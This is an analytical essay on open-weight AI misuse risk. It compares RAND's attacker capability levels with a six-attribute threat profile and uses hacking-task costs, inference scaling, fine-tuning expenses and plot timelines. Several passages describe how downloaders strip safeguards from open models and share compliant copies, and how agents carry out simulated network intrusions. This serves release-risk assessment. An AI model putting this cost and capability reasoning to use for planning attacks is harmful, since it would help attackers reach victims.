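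### How many attempts a budget buys

AISI also compared the cost of individual hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, the closed model it roughly matched on these tasks. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing each budget by these prices gives the following numbers of tasks.

| Level and budget | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
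|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, $1,000 | 3,571 | 80 | 163 | 65 |
| OC2, $10,000 | 35,714 | 800 | 1,633 | 659 |
| OC3, $1 million | 3.57 million | 80,000 | 163,000 | 65,900 |
| OC4, $10 million | 35.7 million | 800,000 | 1.63 million | 659,000 |
| OC5, $1 billion | 3.57 billion | 80 million | 163 million | 65.9 million |

Each comparison behind these counts covers only tasks that both models solved every time, so it leaves out the hard ones, where an attacker would also have to pay for failures. The two pairs may have been compared on different tasks, so the $0.28 and $6.12 figures can't be used to calculate how much cheaper V4-Pro is than GLM-5.2. AISI used advertised prices but ran the open models on other providers' machines, and it warns that real costs may differ. It also gave models five attempts at each task without specifying whether the price covers one attempt or all five. If it covers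 all five, the budgets buy five times as many attempts.

DeepSeek has also raised its prices, most steeply for cached tokens, which now cost about twelve times as much at peak hours. If the whole $0.28 had gone on cached tokens, the task would now cost about $3.40 at peak, and $1,000 would still cover 294 tasks. The security company Enclave reported much lower costs for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, which broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in Enclave's benchmark in runs that cost $4.65 in total, or roughly 40 cents each (Tsarimi, 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*). Enclave counted only the runs it accepted, so any discarded runs would add to the cost.

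An amateur can afford even closed models, since $1,000 buys 80 tasks with Opus 4.5. Token prices are therefore a poor explanation of why someone with OC1 resources can't use a closed model for an attack. The main obstacle is that the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and ban accounts. Releasing the weights removes that obstacle for attackers with any budget. It also lowers the price, but that matters less.

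Being able to afford thousands of attempts doesn't make them all useful. Nobody could make 3,571 clumsy attempts on a single well-defended network without being noticed. Many attempts are more useful to an attacker who has many targets, or who is studying a private copy of some software, where a failed attempt uses up only tokens.

### Longer attempts

An attacker can also spend more on each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, tested how much this helps. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than most evaluations allow, and gave them a tool for condensing their history so they could keep track of it. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only with a budget above 10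 million tokens.

If a budget of B₀ tokens gives a success rate of s₀, and each doubling adds k percentage points, then a budget of B gives roughly

s = s₀ + k × log₂(B/B₀)

A tenfold increase in budget is 3.3 doublings, and a hundredfold increase is 6.6. If each doubling adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, the hundredfold jump from OC2 to OC3 adds only twice as many points as the tenfold jump from OC1 to OC2. This assumes the pattern continues far beyond the range anyone has measured, and it can't continue forever because no success rate exceeds 100 percent.

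The amateur can afford every token limit that AISI tested. With frontier models, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so $1,000 pays for around 100 attempts. A richer attacker can buy more attempts or aim at more targets, but can't buy a better attempt with the same model within the limits tested.

Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, short attempts would take 40 million tokens per success and long ones 167 million, so short ones would look about four times cheaper. But these averages can hide differences between tasks. The short attempts may be succeeding on the same easy tasks, and no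 number of them will solve a task that needs 30 million tokens of continuous work. In AISI's data on difficult tasks, cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose once the extra tokens only prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that an agent needs thousands of tokens for tasks that take a skilled person a minute, millions for hour-long tasks, and billions for week-long ones. With the mix of tokens used above, a billion tokens cost about $7.50 with V4.1 Flash and $267 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. At RAND's flat rate they would cost $5,000, five times the OC1 budget. AISI has checked the relationship only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a good deal around it.

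Money still can't make up for abilities a model lacks. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, a trivial expense. Yet GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 and then stalled, and V4-Pro did worse than an older closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulation also had no active defenders. Open models have improved since, and Barry now ranks the newer GLM-5.3 first among them in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But an attacker with less than a frontier developer's budget can't speed up the release of an open model that can finish such an attack.

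### Who can afford the largest models

Tse and colleagues attribute most of the misuse risk from frontier models to well-resourced actors. They are right that the largest models are expensive to run and adapt, but how far this supports their argument depends on the actual prices.

The budget constraint is strongest for adaptation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in a compressed format that suits running the model but not training it further. Dugan points out that fine-tuning needs higher precision and therefore more memory. At 16-bit precision the weights alone take 5.6 terabytes, four times as much as in the compressed format. Holding them takes at least three of the eight-GPU machines, or $114 an hour at the lower rental rate, before counting the extra memory that training uses. At that rate, OC1's budget would last less than nine hours, OC2's less than four days and OC3's a year. Fine-tuning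 also needs data, skilled people and probably several failed tries. When OpenAI modelled an attacker retraining one of its own open models, it assumed a seven-figure computing budget, which is at least the $1 million that OC3 has in total.

An attacker has to pay for modification only if the published model can't already do the task. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, so for many hacking tasks the published version is enough. If it isn't, somebody else may already have modified the model and shared the result. Tse and colleagues warn that one modified version can reach a large number of users, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the cost of modification limits the risk to well-resourced actors.

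Their argument applies more narrowly to running the model. It holds only if the model is very large, no smaller one will do, and the attacker can't use a host, perhaps because the model has been altered or the work is too sensitive to show anyone. In that case, an amateur's budget covers about a day on a rented machine. A lone professional's budget at OC2 covers a week or two, which is not very restrictive for an operation that lasts several weeks. "Well-resourced" then means having thousands of dollars, not millions.

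If the attacker can use a host, the size of the model hardly matters, because the host spreads hardware costs over all its customers. Smaller models also weaken the argument. Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud company, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash runs on two Nvidia H200 chips, while V4.1 Flash needs an eight-GPU machine in practice. Even at the November rate for the newer B200, $9.52 an hour, two GPUs cost about $19 an hour, so an OC1 attacker could run V4 Flash privately for two days. The comparison does support Tse and colleagues in one respect, because the newer, better model needs the bigger machine.

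Falling token prices do not reliably make it cheaper to run a private copy of a model. In November, Nvidia's finance chief said that the cost of AI tokens had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, while the rent for a B300 was more than 60 percent higher than at its launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. Both can be true if each chip produces many more tokens per hour. People who buy tokens from hosts benefit from the lower price, but someone who rents a machine for a private copy pays the higher rent and gets cheaper tokens only by using efficient software and keeping the machine busy.

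On this evidence, developers can't treat the cost of running a model as a permanent safeguard. For a model the size of Kimi K3, they can reasonably expect cost to keep amateurs from adapting the weights themselves for now, but not from using them.

### Laboratories, materials and staff

A published model is free and its tokens are cheap, but the rest of a harmful project may still be expensive, depending on what it involves. Much of a cyberattack is computer work that the model can do itself. A biological attack needs a laboratory, equipment, materials and people who can use them, and publishing the weights doesn't lower those costs.

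Suppose two hypothetical projects each need $5,000 of computing. One is a cyberattack with $900 in other costs, and the other is a biological project with $200,000 in other costs. If the computing drops to $50, the cyberattack's total falls from $5,900 to $950, and an amateur with $1,000 can now afford it. The biological project's total falls from $205,000 to $200,050. It remains within the OC3 budget, and the cheaper computing doesn't change who can afford it.

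Extra tokens probably buy less in biology too. AISI tested larger budgets in several fields and found that they help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. HealthBench doesn't test laboratory work, but checking is even harder there, because the model can't tell whether its advice was right until somebody has done the experiment, which takes time and materials. An attacker who spends $1,000 on tokens but has no laboratory can get plenty of advice but can't test it.

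A model could still lower the cost of a biological project if its advice prevented failed experiments or replaced an expert the group would otherwise hire. In the invented example, that saving would have to reduce the $200,000. A developer assessing whether a release puts such a project within OC2's reach should therefore estimate how much staff time and material the model saves, because the price per token is almost irrelevant.

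Cyberattacks also have costs outside computing, such as servers that can't be traced to the attacker and people to handle stolen money. These costs can keep a large extortion campaign out of an amateur's reach even when finding a way into a system costs 28 cents. So knowing an actor's budget is useful only if we also know what the particular harm requires. Zhang allows for this by treating financial capacity as a separate attribute from knowledge and organisation.

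### What earlier spending is worth

RAND warns that total cost, which people often use to judge whether an attack is feasible, is misleading when the attacker is a state. This warning is also relevant to free weights. In RAND's example, people might estimate that "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop" a way of running code through a flaw in the Chrome browser, and conclude that few attackers would bother. But states develop such tools routinely and use them many times, so one more operation costs far less than the total.

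If an attacker spends F on building a capability and m on each use, n operations cost F + nm, or an average of F/n + m each. A state that spends $500,000 on a tool and uses it in 100 operations pays an average of $5,000 plus m per operation. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could afford one operation at that average cost, but not the $500,000 needed before the first.

Publishing weights removes the fixed cost, F, for everybody, because the developer has already paid for the training. The downloader pays only the cost of each operation, m, and doesn't need to run a hundred operations to justify an upfront investment. In this respect, a small attacker gets the advantage that RAND attributes to states, without paying F as a state had to.

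RAND's scale lists no existing infrastructure for OC1, so it doesn't account for an amateur who has downloaded an open-weight model. The model is a piece of infrastructure that no OC3 group could have afforded to build, yet the amateur still meets the OC1 definition in every column.

An attacker using a published model resembles a state only up to a point. A state's tools are valuable partly because they are secret, and defenders can't fix a flaw they don't know about. But anyone can download a published model, so the company under attack can use it to search its own software for flaws at the same price per token. Whether this cancels the attacker's gain depends on how quickly defenders use the model and repair the flaws they find, and repairs require paid staff.

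States have also invested in advantages that free weights don't give a small group, such as interception of communications, legal protection and access to targets that took decades to arrange. Free weights make the group's operations cheap when the main expense was skilled work at a computer, but they don't lower the cost of a laboratory, an agent inside a company or a government's willingness to ignore the operation.

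## Time, headcount and modified copies passed on to others

RAND's definitions limit how long an operation lasts and how many people work on it, as well as its budget. RAND also scores each operation as if its members had only their own resources to draw on. These assumptions make sense for the theft of model weights, but they describe people who use openly released weights less well.

### Why a thief's time matters

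RAND's definitions give no reason why an operation gets several days at OC1 and years at OC5, but the security measures in the same report suggest one. A theft takes place on someone else's network, so the longer it lasts, the more chances the owner has to notice and stop it.

At SL3, for instance, RAND suggests that a developer could limit each approved researcher to one gigabyte of output a month from the systems that hold the weights, and cap the number of accounts at 50. One dishonest researcher would then need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to copy a one-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could make do with a tenth of the file or less. Copying a tenth would take one researcher about eight years, or all 50 together two months. Meanwhile, the developer would watch for unusual traffic and long connections.

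People who misuse a model through the developer's own service also risk being caught, because an SL3 developer adds up each user's suspicious requests across many short sessions.

Neither limit applies to published weights. Downloading Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours over a gigabit connection, and nobody is trying to prevent it. The downloader can then keep the model for years and retry a failed task as often as they like.

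A simple calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise leaves them free to try again. The probability that they ever succeed is

P = p / (p + d)

If p is 2 percent and d is 10 percent, the attacker has a 17 percent chance of succeeding before getting caught. On a private machine, where d is close to zero, the attacker is limited only by how many times they are willing to try. The chance of at least one success is 64 percent after 50 attempts and 98 percent after 200. The values of p and d are invented, and the results hold only if every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If the model can't do the task, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

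A person with $1,000 and a full-time job could therefore spend a year of evenings on a project. They would be at OC1 on RAND's scale for money and headcount but at OC4 for time. Records of terrorist plots suggest that such patience is common. Zhang cites data on 272 cases in the United States between 1980 and 2016 in which researchers could date the planning. Planning took less than a day in about 5 percent of cases and up to ten days in one in five, so most plots took longer than the "several days" of OC1. Almost all took no more than three years.

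### A stored model can become more useful

The software used with a downloaded model can change after release, even though the weights stay the same. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs built for authorised security testing that let a model plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion. Someone who downloaded a model in the spring can connect it to a framework released in the autumn, and the model's developer cannot prevent this.

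New information can also make an old model more dangerous. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from training data one of the most durable protections for open weights, because further training can't easily draw out knowledge the model never learned. But they point out that the model can still use such material if someone supplies it later, for example through a search tool.

A test on the day of release therefore measures the model only with the tools and information available then. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever a model's tools or agent abilities change materially. If a published model does badly in a later test, the developer can only warn people and hold back the next release.

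### The time limits that remain

An attacker still has to reach a target, and the target can change in the meantime. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks were new, so organisations that install updates promptly can block many of these attacks. RAND's SL1 benchmark allows a company two weeks to update most of its devices. SL3 allows two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems.

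Many organisations are much slower to patch. RAND's examples include the SamSam ransomware, which between 2015 and 2018 exploited flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when an attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Patching gives an attacker little time to break into one particular well-run company, but it is much less of a limit on an attacker who will accept any victim, because someone usually hasn't updated.

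Zhang cites the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days. About 42 percent of intrusions were detected within a week, while 12 percent lasted more than six months. An amateur's "several days" would fit within a typical intrusion, so a short time limit alone doesn't rule out a successful attack at OC1.

Physical projects leave other traces. Someone preparing a biological or chemical attack has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and perhaps ask for help. Zhang notes that researchers can reconstruct past plots from financial records, surveillance footage and witnesses. Police can sometimes find the same traces before an attack.

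For a release decision, it therefore makes sense to count only the time when someone else could notice the project. An attacker may plan and practice with a private copy of the model for months without anyone being able to notice. RAND's durations remain a better guide to the later stages, when the attacker enters a network or buys supplies, although people with few resources may also spread those stages over more than a few days.

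### Headcount when agents do some of the work

OC3 corresponds to about ten people and OC4 to about a hundred. Murray and colleagues interpret the lower headcounts loosely, allowing one to three people at OC2, where RAND specifies one.

A larger team has advantages beyond more hours of labour. Zhang argues that larger organisations can divide up specialist work, survive failures, pass on what they learn and pursue several lines of work at once, which a lone actor can't do however skilled they are. AI agents weaken that argument when the work is done on a computer, because one person can run many copies of a model in parallel, give them different tasks and store their notes for later use.

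The labour is cheap if the model can do it. Ten people working for six months put in 260 person-weeks. At a billion tokens per week of skilled work, the low end of AISI's estimate, that comes to 260 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,000 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or $69,000 with Kimi K3.1 Pro at the prices given earlier. An OC3 group could easily afford either. But these figures cover only the hours of work, and a group can't replace a professional by buying more tokens if the model can't do that professional's work.

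So far, attackers seem to use agents mainly to do simple things more often. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Whitehouse (2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer, quotes the agency's finding that attackers can now work faster and more persistently at low cost by using agent frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. A week earlier, Whitehouse had described the activity as "low sophistication but high volume and high pace".

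This looks more like the same people mounting far more OC1 and OC2 operations than like amateurs mounting OC3 operations. If each attack has a 0.5 percent chance of success, ten attacks have about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one break-in, while a thousand produce five on average. The attacker is still one person, and RAND's score for a single operation doesn't reflect the increase in the number of attacks.

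More capable agents could change the level of each operation too. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two closed OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help, though AISI had not planted a route for them to find. No comparable result exists for an open model. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Epoch AI estimates that open models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, open models could match the OpenAI models' December result by mid-2027, soon enough to matter for releases developers are planning now.

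People are still needed, though more at some levels than at others. RAND's OC3 team consists entirely of information security professionals, whereas an OC4 team also includes people who recruit spies or carry out physical operations. If agents could do nine-tenths of all computer work, a ten-person OC3 team would shrink to one person, but a 100-person OC4 team with 40 people working away from computers would shrink only to 46. These proportions are invented, but they suggest that agents do more to close the gap between a lone professional and a criminal gang than the gap between a gang and a state.

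People sometimes take over attacks that agents start. The NCSC found that after agents gained a foothold, people drove some of the activity inside the network.

Needing fewer people can itself help an attacker, because each extra member of a group might make a mistake, quit or talk to the police. A person working with a private model has fewer accomplices, so their project may be harder to detect as well as cheaper. On RAND's scale, however, a small headcount counts only as a sign of low capacity.

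### One team modifies the model, others download it

RAND's cumulative levels show what a strong attacker can do that a weak one can't, but they don't account for the modified copies a strong attacker might pass on to others.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into four types, based mainly on what each can do to the model.

| Type of actor | What they can do |
|---|---|
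| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and use published tricks or ready-made tools to get around its refusals, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Use a single server and public tools to fine-tune or edit the model |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model, edit it, build agents around it and optimise the complete system |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer |

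These types don't correspond neatly to RAND's levels. An experienced hacker may be an ordinary user of AI models, while a machine learning engineer who has never hacked anything may belong to a professional team.

Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between the types matters more than any one of them. A professional team or well-resourced actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users can then download the modified model without needing the skill, data or computing power that went into the change. The actors who can modify the model are therefore not necessarily those who gain most from the modification.

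Downloaders can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. Modified copies already circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, and they comply with nearly all harmful requests. Removal is less certain to work on the newest and largest models, and it can damage a model's other abilities. Tse and colleagues report that current off-the-shelf protections typically fail against the full range of changes a downloader can make. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a protected model and one stripped of its safeguards grows with model size, so a modified copy of a larger model may give its users greater access to dangerous capabilities.

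Only one team has to publish a modified copy. If 100 teams could publish one and each had an independent 3 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 95 percent. The team doesn't need to intend harm, since it might just dislike refusals or want to show that they can be removed.

That reasoning is weaker for changes that make a model better at causing harm. A state or criminal gang that trains a model on its private data has good reason to keep the result to itself, because sharing it would help rivals and let defenders study it. Developers should therefore expect copies without safeguards to spread more readily than copies with new harmful abilities, although leaks remain possible.

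Redistribution also changes how a developer should apply the first test for a newly empowered actor, which is whether the actor can put the weights to harmful use. An amateur who can't afford to fine-tune Kimi K3 may still be able to use a version that someone else has modified, through a host if necessary. The developer therefore needs to ask whether anyone is likely to remove the safeguards and share the result, rather than whether the amateur could remove them.

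Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need to treat a given capability as dangerous sooner in an open model than in a closed one, because an open release reaches all four types at once and the developer can't exclude any of them. They acknowledge that customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. But the developer can then withdraw the service or ban the customer.

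The websites that host models can do some of this for open weights by removing modified copies. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for tracing a copy back to the original model, though people can defeat them with some effort. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Removing a copy from a large site may make it harder for casual users to find, but won't delete it from the computers of people who already downloaded it.

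### What a shared copy leaves out

Someone who receives a modified copy gets the model's knowledge and its willingness to help, but not laboratory access, hands-on skill or money. For biological risks, trials with novices in real laboratories are therefore more informative than tests of a model's answers.

Money can remain a large obstacle even for a group with expertise. Zhang puts the cost of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme at about $69 million in 2026 dollars.

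The gap is smaller in cyberattacks, because someone who downloads a modified model and an attack framework gets much of the labour as well as the knowledge. RAND's report describes an earlier form of this, in which ready-made toolkits such as Metasploit let people with extremely limited expertise search systems for known flaws. RAND could account for such tools in its 2024 feasibility scores because they were already in circulation, but not for models published since. A developer who relies on those scores would therefore underestimate what an OC1 attacker can do.

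## Skill: a single scale or a profile of several attributes

RAND's levels grade skill at breaking into organisations, but someone who wants to do harm with published weights may not need to break into anything.

### Hacking, AI and domain knowledge

Misusing published weights draws on two other skills. One is skill with AI models, such as running a model privately, connecting it to other software or retraining it. The other is domain knowledge, or what the attacker already knows about the field in which they want to do harm. RAND's scale covers domain knowledge fairly well for a cyberattack, where the field is hacking, but an excellent hacker may know nothing about the microbiology needed for a biological attack.

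Three invented attackers show how much a single rank can hide.

| Attacker | Nearest level | Skill with AI models | Domain knowledge | What a model would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone microbiologist with $800 | OC1 | Low | Strong in biology | Help with planning and with experiments that go wrong |
| Ransomware crew of ten | OC3 | Moderate | Strong in hacking, none in biology | Speed and extra labour for hacking, nearly everything for biology |
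| Wealthy terrorist group without scientists | OC3 | Low | None | Basic science, and some way to tell good advice from bad |

The crew and the terrorist group are at the same level but need very different things from a model. The microbiologist is at OC1, the same level as hobbyist hackers, but is the most dangerous of the three actors when the threat is a biological attack.

Suppose a biological project has two stages, planning and laboratory work, and a model helps only with planning. The microbiologist's chance of planning correctly rises from 30 to 60 percent, while their chance of completing the laboratory work stays at 60 percent, so their overall chance of success doubles from 18 to 36 percent. The wealthy group's chance of planning correctly rises from 5 to 50 percent, while its chance in the laboratory stays at 5 percent, so its overall chance rises tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5 percent.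 The group gains more in relative terms and the microbiologist gains far more in absolute terms, and neither result follows from their OC levels.

Some earlier work on biology sorted people by scientific background instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that people with little or no scientific training are more likely to produce a known pathogen or toxin than a new or modified one, whether or not they have AI. It also found that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, and that AI's effect depends on the kind of misuse.

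AI skill may become less of an obstacle as agents improve. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, says language models are useful to people "who know what to ask for", while creating dangerous new organisms takes specialised biological design tools. But the distinction between language models and biological tools is becoming less clear. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, expects people to start sending their biology queries to AI agents. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents and biological tools together may have capabilities that tests of either one alone would miss. If an agent can operate the tools, its user needs less technical skill, but still has to judge whether the results make sense.

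### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes replacing the single rank with a threat actor profile, which describes an attacker by six separate attributes. The proposal began as a master's project at Tsinghua University and is aimed mainly at developers of open-weight models. It bases the attributes for organisation, money and time partly on RAND's levels, and also draws on research into biological weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. Each attribute has four or five tiers, 29 in all.

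| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls their own copy | Builds workflows and tools around models | Changes the weights | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach | Carries out the work and troubleshoots independently | Has intuitive mastery and innovates |
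| Organisational capacity (C) | One person, or two to four sharing all the work | About 4 to 12 people with informal leadership | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Purpose-built resources under the attacker's control | Large facilities that can operate for long periods | No fifth tier |
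| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI. Hacking ability counts as domain knowledge, and only when the harm is a cyberattack. The tiers adapt the seven-grade sophistication scale in OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2021), a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. STIX also describes attackers by type and role. RAND also cites an earlier version of STIX.

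The domain knowledge tiers draw on research into how people acquire skills and reflect the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully pass on in writing. Zhang cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. CLTR's own study of biological misuse likewise separates skill in biological research from skill in AI research, model training and model customisation, and it distinguishes individuals from groups.

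To classify organisation, Zhang uses a model of terrorist groups that another researcher had applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below it: leadership, then separate roles, then central command, and finally a memory that outlasts individual members. The infrastructure tiers depend on whether the attacker can access restricted equipment, whether they control it, and how much they have.

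RAND's OC3 gang has ten people, major attack infrastructure, up to $1 million and several months, which correspond roughly to C2, I3, F3 and T4 in Zhang's profile. For a biological attack, the OC3 definition doesn't specify the other two attributes. Each has five tiers, so this single level covers 25 different profiles. Even the I3 rating is doubtful, because the gang's servers can't replace a laboratory. Zhang's infrastructure attribute also groups different capabilities together, though on a smaller scale, since a private laboratory and a private network of attack servers both count as I3.

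### Where the dollar and time boundaries come from

Zhang derived the financial tiers from what attackers have spent. The main source is a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost under $50,000. The higher tiers are based on a few large cases, including the September 11 attacks, which cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Conti, a ransomware group that spent $6 million in a year. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few examples.

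Most of the examples for the two lowest tiers are conventional attacks, such as an attempted train bombing in Germany and a stabbing that cost at most $75. They show what such attackers have been able or willing to spend, but not what a biological or AI-assisted attack would cost, so Zhang also checked the tiers against current prices. For example, shared laboratory space falls in F2 and a dedicated cluster of AI chips falls in F3.

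| RAND's level | Budget for one operation | Zhang's tier | Money available to the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Up to $1,000 | F1 | Under $1,000 |
| OC2 | Up to $10,000 | F2 | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| OC3 | Up to $1 million | F3 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| OC4 | Up to $10 million | F4 | $1 million to $10 million |
| OC5 | Up to $1 billion | F5 | Over $10 million |

RAND and Zhang both set boundaries at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million. Zhang reports finding these as natural clusters in the data, but they are also round numbers that RAND had already used, so the match is weak evidence that either set is right. The two scales differ between $1,000 and $1 million. Someone with $30,000 exceeds RAND's OC2 budget and so falls under OC3, along with gangs that have $1 million, whereas Zhang puts that person in F2 with people who have $2,000. RAND's boundary is better at separating those who can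 afford a $20,000 attack from those who can't, while Zhang's is better for an attack that costs $60,000.

The two columns also measure different things, since RAND counts the budget for one operation and Zhang counts all the money an actor could put towards its aims. Conti's $6 million a year puts it in F4. If it had spread that money over 100 operations, each would have cost $60,000, well within OC3's budget. A developer who treats F4 and OC4 as equivalent would therefore overrate a criminal gang that splits its money across many operations.

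For time, Zhang uses records of dated terrorist plots and Mandiant's figures on how long intruders go undetected. A quarter of the plots took up to 20 days to plan, another quarter 21 to 95 days, the next 96 to 285 days, and the rest longer. (Zhang gives the interquartile range as 20 to 95 days, but by these figures it is 20 to 285 days, with a median of 95.) The typical plotter therefore belongs in T4.

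Zhang's boundaries at a week, a month and six months match the bands used for Mandiant's data rather than the quarters used for the terrorism data. But Mandiant's data measures the time before detection, which depends on the victim as well as the attacker and leaves out everything the attacker did before breaking in. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies. Zhang includes tiers below a week partly because AI may shorten attacks.

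### Two profiles and what they mean for testing

Zhang's first example is a radicalised graduate researcher, coded [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. This person has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has spent several months on the project, but has little money. The second is a criminal group of five, coded [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. The group has more money and more skill with AI, but knows little about its targets and wants to be paid quickly.

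Neither the researcher nor the group fits obviously into RAND's scale. The researcher has an OC1 budget but is willing to spend more time than OC2 allows. The group has an OC3 budget of up to $1 million but only a few days, as at OC1.

The researcher's profile also shows how strength in one attribute can make up for weakness in another. Zhang cites a 2019 report of a laboratory bench that rented for $4,600 a month, or $18,400 for four months. That is far more than an F1 actor has, but the researcher can use the university's laboratory for free. Judging by budget alone would wrongly rule this person out.

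Zhang suggests how each attribute might affect the design of a test. Applied to the two examples, the suggestions look roughly like this.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group | What testers would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S2 | S3 | Let the researcher run the model privately; let the group build tools around it |
| Domain knowledge | P3 | P2 | Supply the steps each could already do without the model |
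| Organisation | C1 | C2 | Use one tester for the researcher and several who share the work for the group |
| Infrastructure | I2 | I3 | Provide ordinary university equipment or a set of hacking tools |
| Money | F1 | F3 | Limit spending to under $1,000 or to at most $1 million |
| Time | T4 | T2 | Allow months with the model or no more than a week |

The researcher already knows the basic science, so a quiz on biological facts would reveal little about what the model adds. Zhang suggests testing whether it helps as a collaborator or planning aid, with doctoral or postdoctoral scientists as participants instead of second-year undergraduates. But by Zhang's definition, P3 people can already plan an approach. P4 people can also carry out the work and fix problems by themselves, so testers should look at laboratory troubleshooting at least as closely as at planning.

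For the criminal group, Zhang recommends checking how well the model fills gaps in knowledge, that is, whether it speeds up research on a target and whether it lets less experienced people use particular attack methods. Tests should run over several sessions, because the group can keep working on the same target for days.

An actor's profile also affects how many attempts a test should allow. Evaluators often report whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, a measure known as pass@k. Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 attempts better reflects a given actor's time and money. The same model could look fairly safe or very dangerous depending on that choice. If a model succeeds in 4 percent of independent attempts, it has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and a 98 percent chance in 100.

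An attacker benefits from 100 attempts only if they can recognise the one that worked. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit runs, but someone with no training who receives 100 different biological protocols may not know which is correct and can't try them all. The right number of attempts therefore depends on domain knowledge as well as on time and money, so testers can't set each attribute separately.

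### The case for a single scale

The best argument for RAND's levels is that security decisions need an ordered scale. Engineers can design a building around a single level, but they could hardly design one around a long list of different attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, for example, sets out an architecture for running models at SL5.

A scale also becomes more useful as more people use it. Google, SaferAI and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues all use the OC levels, so when they refer to OC3 they at least start from the same headcount and budget. RAND fixed the levels in advance, so a developer can't get a reassuring result by choosing an unusually weak attacker and calling that attacker OC3.

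A single scale loses little information if attackers can buy whatever they lack, because the six attributes would then tend to rise together. In hacking, money can often make up for missing skill, since criminal markets sell exploits, stolen passwords and access to companies' systems.

That argument is much weaker for biology. A group can buy equipment, but if tacit knowledge doesn't transfer well in writing, the group has to find someone who already has it. Approaching scientists about a biological attack also risks exposing the plan. A group can therefore remain well funded but lack domain knowledge, like the wealthy group that has no scientists, and a single rank is most misleading in such cases.

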